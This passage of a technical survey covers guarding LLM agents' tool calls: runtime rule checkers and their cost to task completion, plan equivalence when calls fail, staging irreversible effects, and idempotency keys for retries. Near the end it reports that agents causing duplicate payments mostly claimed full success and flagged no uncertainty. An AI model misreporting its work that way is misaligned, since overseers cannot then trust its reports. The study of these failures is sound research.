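| DynaGuard | 77.1 | 9.6 | 69.4 | 17.0 |
| AgentSpec | 84.1 | 37.4 | 79.3 | 38.7 |
| Agent-C | 100.0 | 53.3 | 100.0 | 35.8 |

The 100% is close to guaranteed, because Agent-C never lets through a call that breaks the rules it was given. The safe completion columns are more informative. Agent-C did best on the retail tasks but slightly worse than AgentSpec on the airline tasks, so generating a replacement doesn't always work better than refusing. The gains were smaller with stronger models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 76.5% to 80.5% on the retail tasks and from 42.0% to 43.5% on the airline tasks, and GPT-5 rose from 71.0% to 73.6% and from 38.0% to 42.8%.

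### Why the two results may both be right

Model size alone doesn't explain the difference, because Qwen3-8B, which is about as small as GLM-4-9B, completed 42.1% of the retail tasks safely with Agent-C. Both systems also let the agent try again, so retries alone don't explain it either.

The coverage of the rules seems a better explanation. Agent-C compares arguments with the recorded trace and the actual state of the tools, so when an agent switches from one forbidden route to another, the check usually applies to the new route too. Sah and colleagues' verifier was a language model with a standing instruction to approve some of the calls that mattered. A check that closes most routes but leaves one open can intercept nearly every forbidden call and still prevent very few unsafe runs. If this explanation is right, the two studies conflict much less than their headline results suggest.

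On the retail tasks, DynaGuard doubled the share of runs without a violation but cut safe completion by more than half. A judge that raises many false alarms would produce this pattern, but Kamath and colleagues don't report how many of DynaGuard's rejections were mistaken.

The comparison by He and colleagues is better evidence that blocking calls can reduce safe completion than the study where the tax got its name. They tested AgentSpec and two other guards that check calls during the run, using four newer models and three sets of tasks. In 36 comparisons with an unguarded agent, the guards lowered safe completion in 27, raised it in eight and left it unchanged in one. Seven of the eight improvements were on the airline tasks. Many of the differences are only a few tasks, and He and colleagues were testing competitors of their own system, but the declines on the other two sets are hard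 to dismiss.

AgentSpec raised safe completion in all six of Kamath and colleagues' comparisons but in only three of these 12. Part of the reason may be how often the unguarded agents broke the rules. The Qwen3 models did so in most runs, so a guard had many violations to prevent, whereas the newer models already followed the rules in 86% to 90% of the retail tasks. GPT-5.4-mini completed 27.2% of those tasks, and 20.2% without a violation. A guard that only prevented violations could therefore have raised safe completion by at most seven points, while each mistaken block could have made a task fail. This doesn't explain the file-handling tasks, where unguarded agents broke a rule about half the time and the guards still usually lowered safe completion.

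He and colleagues' system combines a monitor with a plan that the agent can consult after the monitor blocks a call. On the airline tasks, adding the monitor to the verified plan raised safe completion from 50% to 60% with GPT-5.4-mini and from 38% to 62% with Gemini 3 Flash. Verifying the plan without a monitor had added two percentage points for GPT-5.4-mini and none for Gemini 3 Flash. Most of the improvement therefore came from adding checks on single calls, at least when the monitor had the whole trace and the agent had a plan to consult. He and colleagues didn't test the same monitor without the plan, so the plan's share of the gain is unknown.

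### The measurement that would decide it

Evidence is missing on how often agents complete long plans without a violation. Dantas and colleagues say existing verified systems can handle plans of 5 to 30 actions. The closest test of long plans is the set of 43 file-handling tasks from the Toolathlon benchmark. Without a guard, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 13 of these tasks, but only five without a violation. With He and colleagues' system, it completed eight, all without a violation. The difference of three violation-free tasks out of 43 could easily be due to chance.

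A decisive experiment would give the same model the same tasks in four set-ups:

- no guard,
- a check that sees one call at a time,
- a monitor that remembers the trace,
- the same monitor with a plan verified in advance.

The three guarded set-ups should enforce the same policy as far as each can express it. Someone other than the guards' authors should write the audit, so that failures the guards miss still count against them. The tasks should range from a handful of calls to a hundred or more. To detect a difference of five percentage points when about 20% of tasks succeed, the experiment would need roughly a thousand tasks per set-up, or fewer if it compared results task by task.

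Long tasks are harder for every agent, so a fall in success rate matters only if it differs between set-ups. If the success rate of the monitor with memory falls no faster than that of the verified plan as tasks get longer, checking calls one at a time is enough, provided that the checker remembers the earlier ones. If it falls faster, the agent needs a check of the whole plan before it starts.

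## How side effects make a reordered or rewritten plan non-equivalent

Software often changes a plan after someone has verified it. It may reorder the calls, run several at once, start one before it's clear whether the task needs it, or replace one call with two. Any of these changes can make the plan worse, even if a successful run still ends in the same state.

For the meeting request, emailing Ana before updating the calendar (F, C, S, U) ends in the same state as updating it first (F, C, U, S) if every call succeeds. But if U fails after the email is sent, Ana has the wrong time. The agent can send a correction but can't recall the first message, and she may have rearranged her afternoon before the correction arrives.

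### Comparing plans when a call fails

A useful definition of equivalence therefore has to cover failures. Let $\omega$ stand for one way a run could go, meaning a starting state together with the response of every tool, including which calls fail. If $\Omega$ is the set of situations that matter, two plans are equivalent under a measure $m$ when

$$m(p, \omega) = m(q, \omega) \quad \text{for every } \omega \in \Omega.$$

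Replaying both plans once and comparing the final states tests a single $\omega$, usually one in which everything works.

The proof from declared footprints covers every starting state, but it applies only when both plans make the same calls. An agent that stops at the first failure skips the remaining calls, and the order determines which calls those are. The table shows the outcome of each of the six possible orders if one call fails and the agent stops there.

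| Order | F fails | C fails | U fails | S fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F, C, U, S or C, F, U, S | No change | No change | No change | Meeting moved, Ana not told |
| F, U, C, S | No change | Meeting moved, Ana not told | No change | Meeting moved, Ana not told |
| F, C, S, U or C, F, S, U | No change | No change | Ana told, meeting not moved | No change |
| C, S, F, U | Ana told, meeting not moved | No change | Ana told, meeting not moved | No change |

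All six orders belong to one Mazurkiewicz trace, but they fall into four classes once we account for calls that can fail. Swapping F and C at the start is still harmless. The temporal rule says only that the agent must not announce the new time before the update, so it allows F, U, C, S, even though that order moves the meeting before the agent knows whether it can reach Ana.

No order is best in every column. If the mail server is down, the order F, C, S, U changes nothing, while F, C, U, S moves the meeting without telling Ana. Most users would probably still prefer the second order because the agent can send the email later, but that preference has to come from the task.

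Software that decides which calls may run together tends to overlook this kind of constraint. *ParaAgent* (2026) describes a language-model judge that decides whether one tool call must finish before another. The judge looks for a value that the later call needs, or for a resource that the earlier call creates or changes. An email tool needs neither from the calendar, so the judge would probably let U and S run in parallel. *TraceAegis* (2025) describes a detector for unusual agent behaviour that arranges tools in levels and assumes that tools on the same level can be swapped without affecting the outcome. U and S each follow a lookup, so they could easily end up on the same level.

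Tool calls can also take effect in a different order without anyone rewriting the plan. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, reproduced this in LangGraph, a widely used framework for building agents. LangGraph's standard component for running tools starts all the calls from one model turn together, and each takes effect when it finishes. Khan gave three small models a task with five dependent steps, from creating a database to opening it to live traffic. GPT-4o-mini put several calls into one turn in all 30 runs, and the calls took effect out of order in 22. Llama 3.2 put several calls into one turn in three of 30 runs, with two reorderings. Claude Haiku 4.5 always issued one call at a time.

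Khan simulated the tools' effects and delays, so these figures don't show how often reordering happens in practice. More worryingly, LangGraph listed the results in the intended order in all 33 turns with several calls. A checker that read only this record would have found nothing wrong, even when live traffic had gone to a database that didn't exist yet.

Making the component wait for each call to finish before starting the next removed the reorderings. For the meeting, the software must also cancel S if U fails, because a model that writes both calls in the same turn requests the email before the result of the update is available.

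### Calls that depend on the state, the time or chance

Whether two calls commute can depend on the state in which they run. Suppose an account holds 100 and an agent makes withdrawals of 60 and 50. Whichever it makes first succeeds and the other fails, so the account ends with 40 in one order and 50 in the other. With a balance of 200, both succeed in either order and the account ends with 90. In general, withdrawals of $x$ and $y$ from a balance $b$ fail to commute exactly when

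$$\max(x, y) \le b < x + y,$$

which here means any balance from 60 up to, but not including, 110. At 55, the smaller withdrawal succeeds and the larger one fails in both orders.

A footprint check always keeps the two withdrawals in order, because both write the balance. Declaring that withdrawals always commute would be wrong when the balance can't cover both. Patrick O'Neil's 1986 escrow method allows more concurrency. It sets money aside for each pending withdrawal and accepts a new one only if enough remains to cover it, whether or not the others go through.

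#### Reads that leave a mark

Agents can save time through *speculation*, running a likely next call before the main model has decided on it. *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) lets a weaker model run reads early, assuming that they don't change the state. If a read is wrong, the software deletes it from the agent's history. *Cost-Aware Speculative Execution for LLM-Agent Workflows* (2026) is stricter, requiring that a discarded call leave "no observable trace outside the runtime", but it treats every read-only lookup as meeting that requirement.

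Some lookups fail that test. Opening a message may mark it as read or send its author a receipt. Many services also limit the number of requests. If a calendar accepts three requests a minute, F and two speculative searches use up the allowance, and U fails. Deleting the searches from the agent's history doesn't restore the allowance, and comparing calendar entries before and after the searches wouldn't reveal that it had been used.

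#### Answers that change

Moving a read earlier leaves more time for its result to become out of date. In a scenario Khan constructed, an agent reads a trip date of 14 June and spends several seconds drafting a flight reservation. Meanwhile the user changes the date to 21 June, and the agent books the flight for the old date without any call failing.

A common precaution is to check just before a write whether the record's version number has changed. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* that this check also raises an alarm for harmless changes. Suppose an agent is about to publish a data snapshot that has passed validation. A routine audit note and a failed validation both change the version number, but only the failed validation is a reason to stop. Checking directly whether the snapshot is still valid would distinguish the two.

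Khan also measured how often an outdated value changes an agent's decision. In a controlled task that involved prioritizing support tickets, replacing the old value with the new one changed the decision in 75% of 200 cases. In recorded runs of other agents, the replacement made a difference in all 43 cases for an agent reviewing a document, but in none of 100 cases for an agent that wrote its text without relying on the value. Moving a read is therefore sometimes harmless, but checking whether it is requires information about how the agent uses the value.

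Other tools give varying answers even when nothing has changed. A tool built on a language model may suggest a different email subject line each time. If an agent calls the tool twice to get two suggestions, an optimizer that treats the second call as a repeated read would reuse the first result, and the agent would get the same suggestion twice. Comparing such plans means comparing the sets of results they can produce, or the probabilities of those results.

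### Separating what happened from what the agent observed

*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) provides a notation for such differences. It defines a *workflow* as the group of calls that carries out one task. An *effect history* records what happened in the world, such as a payment going through, separately from what the agent's software observed about each attempt, which is "confirmed", "failed" or "unknown". The two are separate because a payment may have gone through even if the software never received a reply.

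The history also records whether the workflow finished (*commit*) or gave up (*abort*), and whether a later call *neutralized* an effect. An effect *survives* if it reached the outside world and nothing neutralized it. The bad order for the meeting, with a failed update, looks like this:

```
attempt(s1, send_email)
externalize(s1, e1)          # Ana receives the new time
observe(s1, confirmed)
attempt(u1, update_event)
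observe(u1, failed)          # the meeting stays where it was
abort(MoveMeeting)
=> survives(e1)
```

Trofimov and Novikov list eight patterns that a safe history must not contain. Three arise when the agent retries, commits or compensates without knowing whether a call took effect. The table lists the other five, each with a rewriting that can cause it and a comparison that would fail to detect it.

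| Problem | Rewriting | Comparison that overlooks it |
|---|---|---|
| An effect outlives an aborted workflow | Running calls in parallel | Same calls, reordered by separate footprints |
| An effect comes too early | Moving a call earlier | Final states of successful runs |
| An effect depends on a withdrawn branch | Speculating on several branches | Final state of the withdrawn resource |
| Independent executions conflict | Running them in parallel | Each execution checked by itself |
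| An outside reaction outlives the undo | Replacing a call with a call and its undo | Final state of the agent's own records |

The list leaves out the order of effects within one workflow, unless that order contributes to a conflict with another execution. So the misplaced email counts as a violation because it was premature and remained after the workflow aborted, not because S came before U. Trofimov and Novikov don't claim to have proved their list complete, and they leave formal proofs for later work.

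### A flight that outlives the trip

Suppose an agent has 1,500 euros for a trip and books a 900-euro flight and a 700-euro hotel in parallel to save time. Both bookings succeed, but together they cost 1,600 euros. The agent aborts the trip and cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable, so the user has paid 900 euros for a trip that won't happen.

The airline and the hotel keep separate records, so a check that compares the data each booking call reads and writes would allow the two calls to run at the same time. They conflict only through the budget, which belongs to the task and may not exist in either company's system. If both bookings declared that they read and write the remaining budget, the check would keep them in order.

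Even if the agent makes the bookings one after the other, their order determines whether it can back out without losing money. If it books the flight first, it has 600 euros left and has to find a cheaper hotel or lose the fare. If it books the cancellable hotel first, it has 800 euros left, which isn't enough for the flight, but it can cancel the hotel without a loss, assuming there is no fee. The best plan is to check both prices before booking anything, which requires both companies to offer quotes that don't create a booking.

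### An offer letter before approval

A hiring agent could save a day by sending an offer letter while it waits for a manager's approval. If the manager approves, the records look the same as if the agent had waited. If the manager refuses, the candidate has an offer that the company doesn't intend to honour. Comparing only successful runs, in which the manager approves, would make the two orders look equivalent.

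Trofimov and Novikov count an early effect that might not survive as a violation only if the system has promised to hold such effects back. Under a weaker promise, to undo whatever it can after an abort, the system may act early. Somebody has to choose which promise the user needs before anyone can call two plans equivalent. Early action is probably fine for a restaurant reservation with free cancellation, but not for an offer letter.

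### Invitations to a room that nobody holds

An agent may speculatively explore several branches of a plan and keep only one. In one of Trofimov and Novikov's examples, the first branch temporarily reserves a meeting room, and the second reads the reservation and sends invitations that name the room. The agent then keeps the second branch, aborts the first, and releases the room. The reservation system is left as if the first branch had never run, but the guests have invitations to a room that nobody has booked.

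This resembles a *dirty read* in a database, where one transaction uses data that another later withdraws. Although the reservation was reversible, cancelling it makes the invitations wrong.

The remedy is to track which calls depend on a branch and cancel them if the branch is cancelled. *Speculative Interaction Agents* (2026) describes a system that cancels any call that depends on the output of a cancelled one. This works for calls that haven't run yet, but it can't undo an invitation that has already been sent. The dependency may also be hard to detect if the second branch read the room number from the calendar instead of receiving it directly from the first.

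Khan tested a closely related failure in 600 sessions with three models. One agent wrote a plan for a support ticket, another acted on it, and a supervisor could then withdraw the plan. Supervisors withdrew between 0% and 44.5% of the plans, depending on the model. In all 120 sessions with a withdrawal, the second agent's result stayed in place under a system without dependency tracking and was removed under a system that also withdrew dependent results. Both outcomes follow from the design, so the test shows that the tracking works, but not how often agents need it.

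### Two agents that each succeed

Conflicts can also arise between independent executions. If two coding agents start from the same version of a file and publish incompatible updates, the result may depend on which update arrives last, even though each agent's own trace looks correct.

Giving the agents separate files to write, a common precaution, isn't sufficient. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a counterexample from a live Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines that runs many services together. Agent A had to repair every service running a faulty version of its software, while Agent B had to prepare a trial copy of one of those services for the next release.

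1. A listed the services and found three to repair.
2. B read the version of its service, which was still the faulty one.
3. B created the copy with that version.
4. A repaired the three services on its list.

Both agents reported success, but the copy still had the faulty version. If A had finished before B started, B would have copied the repaired version. If B had gone first, A would have found the copy and repaired it too. The parallel run therefore isn't equivalent to running the agents one after the other, in either order.

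A and B conflicted because each read something that the other later changed, even though they never wrote to the same object. The full footprint condition would detect this conflict only if the checker applied it to both agents' complete runs, not just to neighbouring calls within one plan. On ten tasks that Lyu and colleagues designed to cause such conflicts, uncoordinated agents passed 13% of the trials.

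### What an undo leaves behind

Replacing a call with the same call followed by its undo looks harmless if you check only the agent's own records. *Speculative Actions* (2025) accepts this kind of rewriting. It limits speculation to mistakes the agent can reverse, but counts a refund or a replacement as reversing them.

However, a *compensation* such as a refund is a new event and doesn't erase the first one. Trofimov and Novikov give the example of an agent that makes an offer to a supplier and later withdraws it. The supplier has already acted on the offer, for instance by ordering materials. The agent's records show no open offer, as if it had never made one, but the supplier's order still stands. No call by the agent can reverse that order, because the agent didn't place it. A measure that includes effects visible to outsiders would distinguish this plan from one with no offer, if it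 also covers temporary effects.

Compensations have more ordinary limits too. A hotel may charge a cancellation fee, the refund itself may fail, or the first call may have destroyed the information needed to reverse it. Lyu and colleagues address the last problem by preparing the undo in advance. For example, before an agent deletes a database, their software saves a copy of its structure and contents. The copy can restore the database, but it can't undo the disruption to anyone who needed the database in the meantime.

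*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) measured how often an action that can't be undone still takes effect when an agent's workflow aborts. In each of 500 trials, a workflow that included sending an email aborted for a reason such as a failed tool, a losing speculative branch or a timeout, so the email should not have gone out. Without protection, it went out in all 500 trials. With *sagas*, an old database technique that pairs each step with a compensating action meant to undo it, the email still went out in 400.

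### Holding effects back until the task is settled

The strongest solution to these problems is to *stage* effects that the agent can't undo. When the agent calls the mail tool, the software puts the message in an outbox and tells the agent that the message is waiting. The software then *gates* the commit, releasing the message only after the other calls have succeeded. In 500 trials, Mohammadi and colleagues' system, which works this way, sent all 500 intended emails and no unwanted ones.

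Staging also makes more orders equivalent. With an outbox for the meeting request, S only prepares the email, and the outbox sends it after U. If U fails, Ana receives nothing. If sending fails, the meeting has moved and Ana doesn't know yet, whatever the original order. Five of the six orders then have the same result in every column of the failure table. The exception is F, U, C, S, because U can still move the meeting before C fails.

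A checker can also examine all pending effects together before they are released. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a log containing a secret key, summarises the log, and prepares a message to colleagues. Each call looks reasonable by itself, so the checker has to trace the data from the log to the message to find the leak. Their system stopped forbidden effects in all 45 test workflows, compared with 14 for checks modelled on existing defences, though Chen and colleagues built those checks themselves.

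Speculating only on safe calls loses some time. *SPECMEM* (2026) reports a simulation in which a system ran calls early only if their tools declared them safe. In each stream of 400 calls, it ran about 214 safe calls early but held back about 41 unsafe ones that would have been correct. That seems a modest loss if the alternative is sending the wrong email.

Other limits are harder to remove. If the user asks the agent to email both Ana and Ben, the mail server may fail after the software releases the first email. The agent then can't recall Ana's email or be sure of sending Ben's. Mohammadi and colleagues acknowledge that no software above the tools can guarantee that several irreversible effects all happen or none do, because the tools would have to take part. Their system also makes reversible bookings immediately, so a hotel can react to a reservation before the agent cancels it. The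 gate also depends on correct labels. When the team deliberately mislabeled the email tool, 300 of the 500 unwanted messages went out.

### When an agent has to act in order to learn

An agent can't hold back every effect if it needs to see the reaction to one before it can continue. Trofimov and Novikov give the example of a negotiation, where the agent can't learn how the other side will respond without making an offer. Lyu and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with live servers. An engineer's agent often has to apply a change and watch what happens before it can choose the next step, and nobody can copy the whole live system to rehearse on.

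For these tasks, the best available guarantee may be that the system compensates as far as possible. Lyu and colleagues let agents change the live system immediately, but every reversible change needs an undo that the software can run later. When one agent changes something another has read, the software notifies the second agent, which decides whether its plan is still sound. On the ten tasks with conflicts, correctness stayed within 5% of running the agents one after another, and the work finished 1.4 times as fast. Emails and payments still have to wait until every agent earlier in the agreed order has finished.

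Fewer reorderings are equivalent when a call with side effects also gathers information the plan depends on. Suppose the agent has to ask Ana whether 3 pm suits her before it moves the meeting. If it moved the meeting before she replied, it would be guessing her answer. Calls that don't depend on her reply can still be reordered, but a plan that asks first is not equivalent to one that announces the new time first, even if Ana says yes. If she says no, a question also leaves much less to undo than an announcement.

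## Retrying a call whose outcome is unknown

Suppose an agent calls a payment service to pay a contractor's invoice for 400 and gets no reply. The request may have been lost before it reached the service, or the payment may have gone through and only the reply was lost. The agent can't tell which, so the call has an *unknown outcome*. Software commonly retries a call when no reply arrives, which turns a plan with one payment call into a plan with two. A retry therefore changes the plan, usually without anyone checking the change.

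The two plans are equivalent only if the first call had no effect and never will, or if the call is idempotent. U is idempotent with respect to the calendar's final state, because setting the meeting to 3 pm twice leaves it at 3 pm. If the calendar notifies guests of every update, though, they get two notices. S isn't idempotent, since Ana gets two emails. Even an idempotent call is safe to repeat only if nothing relevant has changed between the two calls. If the user moves the meeting to 4 pm after the first U, a late retry moves it back to 3 pm.

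### Three wrong guesses

Trofimov and Novikov label the three mistakes an agent can make by acting before it knows a call's outcome. Calling again can lead to A1 (duplicated effect), continuing as if the call had worked can lead to A2 (missing committed effect), and trying to undo the call can lead to A3 (orphaned compensation).

| Agent's next step | Payment never ran | Payment went through | Payment still on its way |
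|---|---|---|---|
| Pays again | Paid once | Paid twice (A1) | Paid twice (A1) |
| Reports success | Unpaid but reported as paid (A2) | Paid once | Paid once, a little later |
| Sends a refund | Refund of money nobody paid (A3) | Payment undone | Refund may find nothing, and the payment then stands |

An unconditional refund counts as a violation as soon as the agent issues it, even if the payment turns out to have gone through, because the agent was guessing. The agent doesn't have to guess if the refund tool looks up the payment and refunds only what it finds. Abandoning the task without a refund is also risky, since the payment may have gone through. Waiting avoids these mistakes but leaves the task unfinished.

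Traditional distributed databases face the same uncertainty only temporarily, because the participants run a recovery protocol until they agree on what happened. An outside payment service runs no such protocol with the agent, so the outcome stays unknown until the service offers a way to check it or to repeat the call safely.

### Idempotency keys

According to AWS's *REL04-BP04 Make mutating operations idempotent*, it is relatively simple to perform an action at most once or at least once. An agent that never retries does the first, and an agent that retries until it gets an answer does the second. Performing the action *exactly once* usually requires help from the service, most often through an *idempotency key*, a unique string that identifies one intended action. Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, part of a payment company's documentation, describes the procedure:

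1. The client generates a random key for the payment and sends it with the request.
2. Once the service starts executing the request, it saves the response under that key.
3. If no reply arrives, the client sends the same request with the same key.
4. The service recognises the key, checks that the parameters match the original ones, and returns the saved response without paying again.

The client has to send an idempotency key with the first attempt and reuse it on every later one. If the client generates a new key for the retry, the service treats the retry as a new payment. AWS warns developers of workflow software that a key generated in the wrong place changes when the software replays the workflow.

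Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, compute the key instead of drawing it at random:

$$k = \text{hash}(\text{agent},\ \text{type of action},\ \text{content},\ \text{time bucket}).$$

Their software uses the same key for every attempt it makes within a call. But if the model makes the call again, the key changes whenever the clock has moved into the next time bucket or the model has worded the email differently. The opposite error can occur when the user wants two identical payments in quick succession, because both get the same key and the service drops the second.

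Keys also expire. Stripe keeps them for at least 24 hours, and after it deletes one, a request with the same key starts a new payment. Chargebee's *Idempotent requests* gives a window of only 30 minutes, so an agent that waits overnight for a manager's answer can't rely on a Chargebee key.

### Reading back before calling again

Without a key, the agent can check the list of recent payments and pay again only if the payment isn't there. Mansoor and colleagues built this check into a wrapper, a piece of code between the model and its tools. In 300 runs with Gemini Flash-Lite, agents activated customer accounts or recorded invoices while simulated tools timed out, returned old data or completed only part of a write. At the highest fault level, agents that simply retried caused a duplicate in 72% of the customer runs and 76% of the invoice runs. With the wrapper, both figures fell to 20%.

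Success on the customer task rose from 64% to 100% at that fault level. A fifth of those successful runs still contained a duplicate action, so the success measure can't have required every action to happen exactly once.

In a separate test on the customer task, agents that checked but never retried caused duplicates in about 20% of runs and succeeded in about 80%. Agents that checked and then retried caused duplicates in about 28% and succeeded in about 72%. The difference may be due to chance, but retrying showed no benefit.

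A check can mislead because a request may still be on its way when the agent reads. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves that no strategy based only on reading can get around this. Suppose a call without a key times out at time $t_0$, and compare two cases. In one, the request never runs. In the other, it runs at $t_0 + \delta$. Reads show an effect only after a lag $\lambda$. Any strategy that always finishes the task in the first case within some time $T$ has to call again by $t_0 + T$. If

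$$\delta > T + \lambda,$$

every read up to that point gives the same result in both cases, so the strategy also calls again in the second case. The original request then takes effect as well, and the user pays twice.

If the maximum request time $\Delta$ is known, the agent can wait until $t_0 + \Delta + \lambda$ to read, but few services publish such a limit.

#### What current models do

Li measured how agents behave by simulating six services (social posts, billing, tickets, mail, a database and software deployment) and injecting twelve kinds of fault. A program compared each run with a hidden record of every effect. The study covers 25,930 runs with nine models. For each of the eight models that completed the main test, the table gives the share of runs with a duplicate. The first column of figures covers faults that an immediate read can clear up, such as a lost reply.

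| Model | A read can settle it (%) | Request still on its way (%) | Request delivered twice (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 | 25 | 74 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0 | 46 | 74 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 65 | 74 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 68 | 74 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14 | 59 | 74 |
| Grok 4.7 | 11 | 72 | 75 |
| MAI-Code 1.1 Flash | 43 | 70 | 75 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 21 | 71 | 75 |

The best models almost always read before retrying, which works well as long as the read can show what happened. If the request is still on its way, they find nothing and call again. The last column hardly varies because the agent sends one request, gets a normal reply, and never learns that the network delivered the request twice. Only a key on the original request can prevent that duplicate.

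These rates are probably lower than they would be in everyday use, because every task told the agent to perform each action exactly once. Without that instruction, duplicates from requests still on their way rose from 58% to 71% in a comparison of six models.

Agents that waited before calling again did no better. All 123 that waited at least a minute while the request was still on its way produced a duplicate. Nearly all were using a service whose reads lag behind its writes, and they had waited for the documented lag, counting from when they received the error. But the lag starts only when the request takes effect, which hadn't happened yet.

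Li also tested software that enforces a fixed wait before it checks and lets a repeated call through. When requests always took effect after 90 seconds, a two-minute wait gave exactly-once results in 99% of runs. When the delay varied between 40 seconds and two hours, a five-minute wait gave exactly-once results in 67% of runs and an hour's wait in 84%, but with the hour's wait the average run took 50 minutes. With keys on every write and software that attached them, 94% of runs gave exactly-once results, and the average run took a minute and a half.

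Models can duplicate more writes when they have a way to check the outcome than when they have none. The stronger models duplicated 28% of non-idempotent writes when they could check an up-to-date list, 31% when the list was delayed, and 13% when they had no list. Without a list, they usually asked a human operator. The simulated operator always knew what had happened, so asking a real person would probably help less.

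### Reconciling two records

A key can prevent a second payment without revealing whether the first one happened. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* tells developers to treat a general server error as indeterminate, because the operation may have had effects despite the error. In the older version of its interface, Stripe saves that error under the key and returns it on every retry. Li proves that repeating a call with the same key until the service acknowledges it gives exactly one effect, but when Stripe keeps returning the saved error, the acknowledgement may never come.

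The remaining option is *reconciliation*, which compares the agent's own record of what it attempted with the service's record of what happened. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested a system that works as follows:

1. It writes the intended action to a ledger that survives a crash, and marks it as in progress.
2. It calls the tool with a key that it derives from the action's identifier and content.
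3. When the call succeeds, it saves evidence of the result and marks the action as complete.
4. After a crash or a missing reply, it looks for that evidence. If it finds none, it asks the target system, which can show that the effect happened, show that it didn't, or leave the question open.

Xu replayed 96 saved model responses through this system and several simpler versions, so no model made decisions during the test. In one set of trials, the reply was lost or arrived late after the action had taken effect. With either fault, three simpler versions without stable keys each repeated the effect in 33 of 50 trials, while the full system never did. The table combines the two faults for the Linux runs.

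| Version | Trials with a repeated effect | Trials with the outcome left unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Each simpler version | 66 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Full system without reconciliation | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Full system | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

Reconciliation established the call's outcome, but it didn't prevent duplicates, since there were none without it either. The stable key and a target that honours it probably prevented them, though the test doesn't separate their effects.

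The figure of 33 out of 50 depends heavily on the mix of actions. The simpler versions repeated all 16 alerts and all 17 ticket updates, but none of the 17 status changes, because the target rejected any change whose starting condition no longer held. The repeated ticket updates may have left the tickets exactly as one update would have, so a comparison of final states could treat 17 of the 33 duplicates as harmless.

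The full system processed about a seventh as many actions per second as the simplest version. It also did not mark an action as complete without saved evidence, so when Xu made those saves fail, it left 75 of 100 actions unresolved. These results come from 24 constructed cases and a target that Xu controlled.

### Model, harness or tool

The four studies differ on where to put the guarantee, but their results are fairly consistent. Li separates the effects of the model, the *harness* (the software that runs the model and passes on its calls) and the tool's contract on duplicates. For faults where a read can establish the call's outcome, the model accounted for 53% of the explained variation in duplicates. For other faults, the contract accounted for 81% and the model for 8%.

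That last comparison understates how much the choice of model matters for requests still in transit, because it also includes requests delivered twice, which no model can detect. For requests still in transit, duplicate rates ranged from 25% for GPT-6 Astra to 72% for Grok 4.7. In one example run, Astra asked the operator instead of guessing.

Still, changing the tools helped more than choosing the best model. Li let every non-idempotent write accept an optional idempotency key and changed nothing else. The agents attached keys in 98% of the runs with a fault, without software to do it for them. The table gives duplicate rates pooled across four models.

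| Fault | Few tools accept keys (%) | Every non-idempotent write accepts a key (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reply lost | 9 | 4 |
| Misleading server error | 21 | 6 |
| Batch only partly done | 25 | 0 |
| Request still on its way | 61 | 9 |
| Request delivered twice | 74 | 7 |

Among late requests, none of the 432 retries that reused the original key caused a duplicate. Of the 56 retries whose first attempt had no key, 68% caused a duplicate. In two other retries the agent changed the key, for example by adding "-retry1" to the end, and both caused a duplicate.

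Models can also pick the wrong key. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gave models a timeout, a clear description of how keys work and the original key, then added a second, useless key to the prompt. GPT-5.6 Luna retried with the original key in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt called the second one an "Alternative key string". When the prompt called it a "Candidate recovery key", Luna retried with the original in only 10 decisions, used the wrong key in 11 and left 19 unresolved. The larger models GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra got all 40 right under every description. The models ran without extended reasoning on four synthetic tasks, so the exact rates mean little, but the errors are a good reason not to let the model handle keys.

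The harness is a better place to manage idempotency keys, because it can create and store a key for each intended action and override whatever key the model supplies on a retry. Li found that three commercial harnesses and a minimal one produced duplicates at almost the same rate, 26% to 30%, and concludes that the harness has little effect, but that conclusion covers only harnesses that behave alike. When Li added software that silently retried failed calls up to three times, exactly-once success fell from 72% to 50%, because the duplicates happened before the model received any error.

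A safeguard can also increase duplicates. In one version, the model was told that the software would check before any identical retry. GPT-6 Sol then asked the operator less often, and its duplicates from late requests rose from 50% to 71%, because the check couldn't detect those requests either.

The most defensible division of work is therefore for the tool to detect repeated calls, the harness to store the key and the ledger, and the model to decide whether the task still needs the action. If the tool doesn't accept a key and a read can't show whether the action happened, no improvement to the model or harness can guarantee that it happens exactly once. The agent then has to wait or ask someone.

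### When the evidence can't settle the outcome

Liu and colleagues give a rule for when an agent may call again. Let $W$ be the set of all histories consistent with what the agent has observed. A retry is justified if a valid key protects it, or if

$$\text{for every } w \in W:\quad \text{the first attempt has ended in } w \text{ and had no effect.}$$

The payment's absence from the list doesn't justify a retry, because $W$ still includes histories in which the payment arrives later. Under this rule, such a retry is unjustified even if it happens to produce the right outcome. With the misleading key description, 11 of the 41 exactly right outcomes came from unjustified retries, so scoring outcomes alone would have given credit for lucky retries.

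A verifier can use the same set. If $E(T)$ contains the executions that the task permits, the verdict should be

- "conforms" if every history in $W$ is in $E(T)$,
- "doesn't conform" if none is,
- "unknown" otherwise.

Mansoor and colleagues' check has a third value for inconclusive evidence, but their wrapper returns "failure" if the check is still inconclusive after the permitted attempts. If the model treats "failure" as meaning that the payment didn't happen, it may well make the payment again, which is the mistake the wrapper is supposed to prevent.

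Agents often fail to report that an outcome is uncertain. In Li's main test, 1,279 runs contained a duplicate, and in 90% of them the agent reported the task as completed. In 80% it also listed no action as uncertain, although the reporting tool had a field for uncertain actions. A verifier therefore shouldn't accept the agent's report as evidence that the outcome is known.

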